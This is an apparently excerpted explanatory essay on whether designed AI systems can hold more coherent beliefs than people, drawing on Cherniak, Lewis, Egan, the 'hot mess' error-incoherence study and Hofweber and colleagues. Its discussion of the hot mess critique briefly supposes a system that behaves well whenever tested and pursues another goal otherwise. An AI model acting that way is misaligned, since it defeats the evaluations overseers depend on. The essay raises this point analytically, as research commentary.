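A stronger guarantee is possible in mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps. The theorem is already written in the checker's language, so nobody has to translate the proof afterwards. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

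Ordinary claims about the world do not follow from axioms, so a solver cannot verify them by logic alone. It would accept Model B's four answers about Marie Curie, which are consistent but mostly wrong, unless it were given the correct date of her death as a premise.

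## Could a designed system be more coherent than a human mind?

On some tasks, language models are already more coherent than people. GPT-5, for instance, committed the conjunction fallacy about a third as often as human participants. On other tasks, such as choosing between risky options described as gains or losses, models that answered directly could be at least as inconsistent as people. The companies that built these models had many goals besides coherence, so the results do not show how coherent a system could be if its designers made coherence their main aim.

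### What designers can do

A person who wants more coherent beliefs has to notice a conflict and then think it through. Designers can choose everything a model reads from the start of its training and ask it the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, neither of which is possible with a person. They can also ask it thousands of related questions in separate sessions, find the contradictions, retrain it, and restore the old version if the new one is worse.

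They can also attach a memory that records why the system holds each belief. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, traces this idea to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a separate module that manages the beliefs of a problem-solving program. Such a module might record that "Curie was not alive when the war began" rests on two dates. If someone corrects one of the dates, the module withdraws the conclusion until the program finds new support for it. A person may go on believing a conclusion long after forgetting the reasons for it.

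People use tools too. A scientist with a notebook and a solver may be far more consistent than the same scientist without them, so the fair comparison is between a person with tools and a model with tools. The model has an advantage because its designers can make the system act on the tool's results automatically, while a person can ignore them. Salla and colleagues attached a solver to a model, and whenever the model failed to repair a conflicting answer, the system changed that answer to "unknown".

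However, a model's weights are not a list of statements. Designers can look for contradictions by asking the model questions, but they cannot ask every question, and even a complete list of the model's beliefs might be impossible to check for consistency.

### How much any reasoner can check

One sure way to test whether beliefs are consistent is to draw up a truth table, with one row for every combination of true and false, and look for a row that makes all the beliefs true. If the beliefs involve n logically independent propositions, the table has 2ⁿ rows. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, which works out to about 2.9 × 10²³ rows per second.

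| Independent propositions | Rows in the table | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 millionths of a second |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 51 days |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 145,000 years |
| 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 38 billion years |

Cherniak took the universe to be 20 billion years old, so a computer that had started on the last table at the big bang would still be working on it. Today's estimate of 13.8 billion years lowers the limit by only one proposition, because each added proposition doubles the size of the table. Cherniak roughly estimated that an adult's mind holds 2.3 million words, facts, memories and goals.

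This is a limit on one very slow method. If the 138 propositions formed 23 unrelated groups of six, each group could have its own table, and the tables would have only 1,472 rows in total. A solver can also skip many rows. If one of the beliefs is simply "It is raining", the solver can discard the half of the table in which it isn't raining. Engineers routinely use solvers to check designs with far more than 138 propositions.

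No known method is fast in every case, though. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) note in *Are Language Models Rational?* that testing statements of this kind for consistency is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given row makes all the beliefs true, but finding such a row may take very long. Most computer scientists expect every general method to be slow on some cases. This would follow from the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists among the field's important open problems.

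Statements with "all" and "some" are even harder to check. Cherniak points out that, by a theorem of the logician Alonzo Church, no procedure can work out in every case whether such a statement follows from given premises, however much computing power it has.

These limits apply to brains as well as computers. No reasoner can be guaranteed to find every contradiction among its beliefs, whatever those beliefs are, but a designed system might still find many more than people do, just as a chess program can beat every human player without playing perfectly.

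### Separate bodies of belief

In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis gave an example of inconsistency from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but the three cannot all be true. Lewis said that different beliefs guided him in different situations, so he never used all three at once. Once he put them together, he changed his mind about the directions.

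Philosophers call this view of the mind fragmentation. In *Seeing and believing*, Egan (2008) contrasts it with the usual idealised picture, in which a person has a single consistent set of beliefs that includes everything the beliefs entail and guides every action. On the fragmented view, a person can have information for one purpose and lack it for another, as Egan (2021) discusses in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. For example, a practised typist may hit the right keys without being able to say which letter is to the right of G.

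Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, attributes fragmentation to how people store beliefs. People can compare beliefs only while holding them in short-term memory, which has room for only about six items. Everything else sits in long-term memory, which works rather like a filing system. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds left clear spots in their bacterial cultures and that a clear spot meant bacteria were not growing. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory, so they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing.

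The failure can also be dangerous. Cherniak describes a man who knows that flames ignite petrol but holds a lit match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He needs light, so he thinks of the match as a lamp and not as something that starts fires.

Still, keeping beliefs apart has benefits. Searching the right file is much faster than searching everything. The separation also stops errors from spreading. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, but Lewis's inconsistent beliefs about the railway did not lead him to absurd conclusions about anything else.

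Egan suggests a third benefit of fragmentation: it may protect people from errors in perception. Perception produces beliefs immediately, and some of them are wrong. Suppose someone thinks they glimpse a friend at a station, but had believed the friend was abroad. If the person immediately revised all their other beliefs to fit the new one, they would conclude that the friend had come home early and would have no remaining reason to doubt what they saw. If the new belief stays separate for a while, the person can check it against the old ones.

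In a philosophy dissertation, Johnston (2022) argues that drawing on an inconsistent set of beliefs can be better than forcing it to be consistent. This seems right when nobody yet knows which belief is wrong, because forcing consistency may remove a true one.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) try to describe what a reasonable fragmented mind would look like. They represent a single state of mind by several sets of probabilities, each for a certain kind of choice. As a person's attention shifts, further obvious logical facts become available, and they choose the option with the highest expected value given what is available. A person can therefore decide reasonably while missing a difficult consequence of what they believe.

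Language models are fragmented in a similar way, because the prompt determines which stored information affects an answer, and a model may be able to use a fact in only one direction. But the fragments can be brought together, because a prompt can hold thousands of statements, far more than a person's short-term memory. Andrews and Sarkar found that one model's forecasts became almost coherent when all the questions were in the same prompt. Designers could also keep separate stores of information for speed and safety and have a program compare them at regular intervals, without waiting, as Lewis had to, for something to bring the street and the railway to mind together.

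### Whether more intelligent systems are less coherent

More capable systems might lose some of these advantages if intelligence makes behaviour less coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, calls this idea the hot mess theory and tested it with a small survey in 2023. Volunteers listed 60 entities: machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which was described to them as acting on a consistent set of goals without undermining oneself. Within each category, the raters tended to judge the more intelligent entities less coherent.

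The survey measures opinions, and the raters often disagreed about coherence. They were a few researchers who knew Sohl-Dickstein, though he did not tell them the hypothesis. He acknowledged that people may find it harder to understand the goals of a more intelligent creature. A crow might look less coherent than a sea anemone only because it does more things that people cannot explain.

Sohl-Dickstein and others later looked for a similar pattern in the errors of language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into two parts:

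error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in the model's average result, and variance is how much the runs differ from that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. When a model writes a program, each run scores 1 if the program passes a test and 0 if it fails, and the target is 1. The table shows three models that each attempt a task ten times.

| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
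|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

In the second row, the average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of the target, so bias² is 0.4², or 0.16. The rest of the error is variance. With a single test like this, error incoherence always equals the pass rate, so the best of the three models has the most incoherent errors. Over many tests, the two can differ. A model that passes the same half of the tests every time and fails the rest has a pass rate of 0.5 but an error incoherence of zero.

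Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now old. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being switched off. The researchers usually ran each model at least 30 times per question.

On every task, error incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question or repair into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

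Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

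Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for wrong goals that developers train into a system by mistake, for instance by rewarding the wrong behaviour.

Critics objected that error incoherence differs from what most people mean by incoherence. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error incoherence of zero, while an almost perfect system can score close to 100 percent if its few mistakes vary. The measure also has little to do with logical contradiction. A model that consistently says both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not contradicts itself, but its error never varies.

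Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. In a revised summary, they use the name "error incoherence" and explain that it describes what a system's errors are like, not how often they occur. They still think the distinction matters for safety, because errors that change from run to run are unlikely to add up to pursuit of a single harmful goal. This defence is reasonable for errors that a test can reveal, but a system that behaved well whenever tested and pursued another goal at other times would show no errors in tests to divide into bias and variance.

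A second objection is that the experiments do not show that longer reasoning makes errors more incoherent. A longer chain of reasoning may allow plausible arguments for more of the possible answers, which would be a property of the question and not of the model. A model might also reason longer on runs where it is less sure. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule out either explanation.

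Another of the paper's results supports the critics. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which should make them reason longer, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused the incoherence, raising the budgets should have increased it. Long reasoning may therefore be mainly a sign that a model is struggling. The comparison is not conclusive, because companies do not publish exactly how these budgets work.

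Averaging several attempts helped more predictably. Averaging o4-mini's answers to the science questions in groups reduced the variance in inverse proportion to group size but left the bias unchanged. Designers can do this with a model but not with a person, though it is of little use for actions that cannot be undone.

The critics also said the results on size are too mixed to support predictions about far more intelligent systems. Hägele and colleagues agree that the relationship is inconsistent, and claim only that making models larger does not reliably make their errors more coherent. The value-ladder experiment on preferences also found no steady improvement with size. These results show that developers cannot count on larger models being more coherent, but they do not show that intelligence prevents coherence.

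### The preface paradox

Even if designers could remove every contradiction from a system, they might not want to. Suppose an author writes a book of 300 independent claims and is 99 percent sure of each one. The author believes every claim but writes in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. This is sensible, because the chance that all 300 claims are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Yet the claims and the preface cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

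Cherniak argues that the number of claims determines whether it is reasonable to say that some of them are false. It is absurd to say "It is raining, and that is false," but realistic to admit that a lifetime's beliefs include a few false ones, since nobody can search so large a set for errors and many conflicts lie hidden between separate files in memory. Probabilities give the same result. If the author makes two claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance of a mistake is only about 2 percent, so the author should not say that there is one. Once there are 69 such claims, a mistake is more likely than not.

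The paradox largely disappears if the author reports probabilities. The author can coherently give each claim a 99 percent chance of being true and still put the chance of at least one mistake at 95 percent. The contradiction arises only when each probability becomes a yes or no, as it did when a majority of consistent authors gave contradictory answers about Marie Curie.

People and chatbots often have to give plain answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 300 questions and then states that at least one answer is wrong. A training score that penalised every contradiction would push it to drop the warning or withdraw answers that are almost certainly right. Either change would make it more consistent but less useful. Designers could avoid this by penalising contradictions only within small groups of answers, where a conflict is good evidence of a particular mistake.

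### Whether models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model that contradicts itself is irrational at all. A person with contradictory beliefs falls short of a standard that applies to people but not, for example, to toasters.

They argue that the answer depends on how developers trained the model. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective. Other mental states don't have to be true, so someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are supposed to help it predict text. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but the text is full of them, so a model that reproduces them may be doing exactly what it should.

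If developers reward truthful answers during post-training, truth becomes one of the purposes of the model's internal states. Those states can then count as beliefs if they represent the world, as Hofweber and colleagues assume they do. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so the model ought to avoid them.

To extend the argument to probabilities, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. They ask it whether a statement is true and compare the probability of all the ways it could agree with the probability of all the ways it could disagree:

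strength of belief = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If a model would agree with probability 0.6, disagree with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question, its strength of belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The method assumes that the model answers sincerely, so it would not work for one that had learned to lie.

They then apply an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model gives a statement and its negation a probability of 0.6 each. Whichever is true, the squared errors are 0.4² and 0.6², which add up to 0.52. If the model gave each a probability of 0.5, the total would be 0.50 either way. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. A system that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

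The proof does not mean that every coherent set is an improvement. Changing the two probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 would also make them coherent, but if the first statement were true, the total error would rise to 1.62. This fits the finding that making a model's forecasts consistent does not reliably make them more accurate.

One weakness of the argument is that human raters reward what they believe is true, which may be false. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that philosophers raise a similar doubt about people, whose senses may show them only how things appear. It is also hard to tell whether a particular contradiction is a failure. A post-trained model learned from contradictory text and was then rewarded for truth, so it may contradict itself because it reasons badly or because it learned the text well. Distinguishing these causes would require training a model from scratch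 on text with a known amount of contradiction.

Developers have a practical reason to want consistency, because a contradiction reveals an error whether or not the model counts as irrational.

### When values conflict

Contradictions about facts always involve a mistake, but conflicts between values may not. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, defends this view against Amodei's hope that a "web of truth" will let models correct their own errors. Someone who finds that two beliefs about geography conflict should become less confident in both until they find the error, but someone torn between two values need not doubt either.

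Queloz draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, some of which conflict, and that no common scale or general rule settles every conflict. Someone who lies to protect a friend's feelings is being both kind and dishonest. Even if kindness matters more in this case, honesty still matters, and the person may regret the lie and later apologise for it. If pluralists are right, a model cannot always fill gaps in its knowledge of values by working out what is consistent with what it already knows. Developers who removed conflicting values from its training data for the sake of consistency would also give it a distorted picture of what people care about.

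Other philosophers deny that such conflicts are real. Those in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if two apparent duties cannot both be met, one of them was not really a duty. Utilitarians hold that only one thing ultimately matters, usually well-being or the satisfaction of preferences, and that honesty and kindness matter because they contribute to it. Pluralists reply that regret shows something of value was lost. This is not decisive, since a utilitarian can also regret the losses that come with the best available choice.

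Even if pluralists are right, a model can describe a conflict of values without contradicting itself. "Honesty counts against this lie" and "Kindness counts in favour of it" can both be true. The only contradiction would be the claim that, all things considered, the person both should and should not tell the lie. Queloz's argument is therefore stronger against coherence, which requires values to support each other, than against consistency.

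Pluralists think people can have good reasons for ranking one value above another in a particular case, even without a general rule. A model might be able to do the same, and researchers could test whether it ranks the values the same way when the circumstances recur, as they could with judges who use discretion. Queloz doubts this would be enough, because even if a model accurately predicted which considerations a person would find relevant, the person who has to act would still have to decide which matters most.
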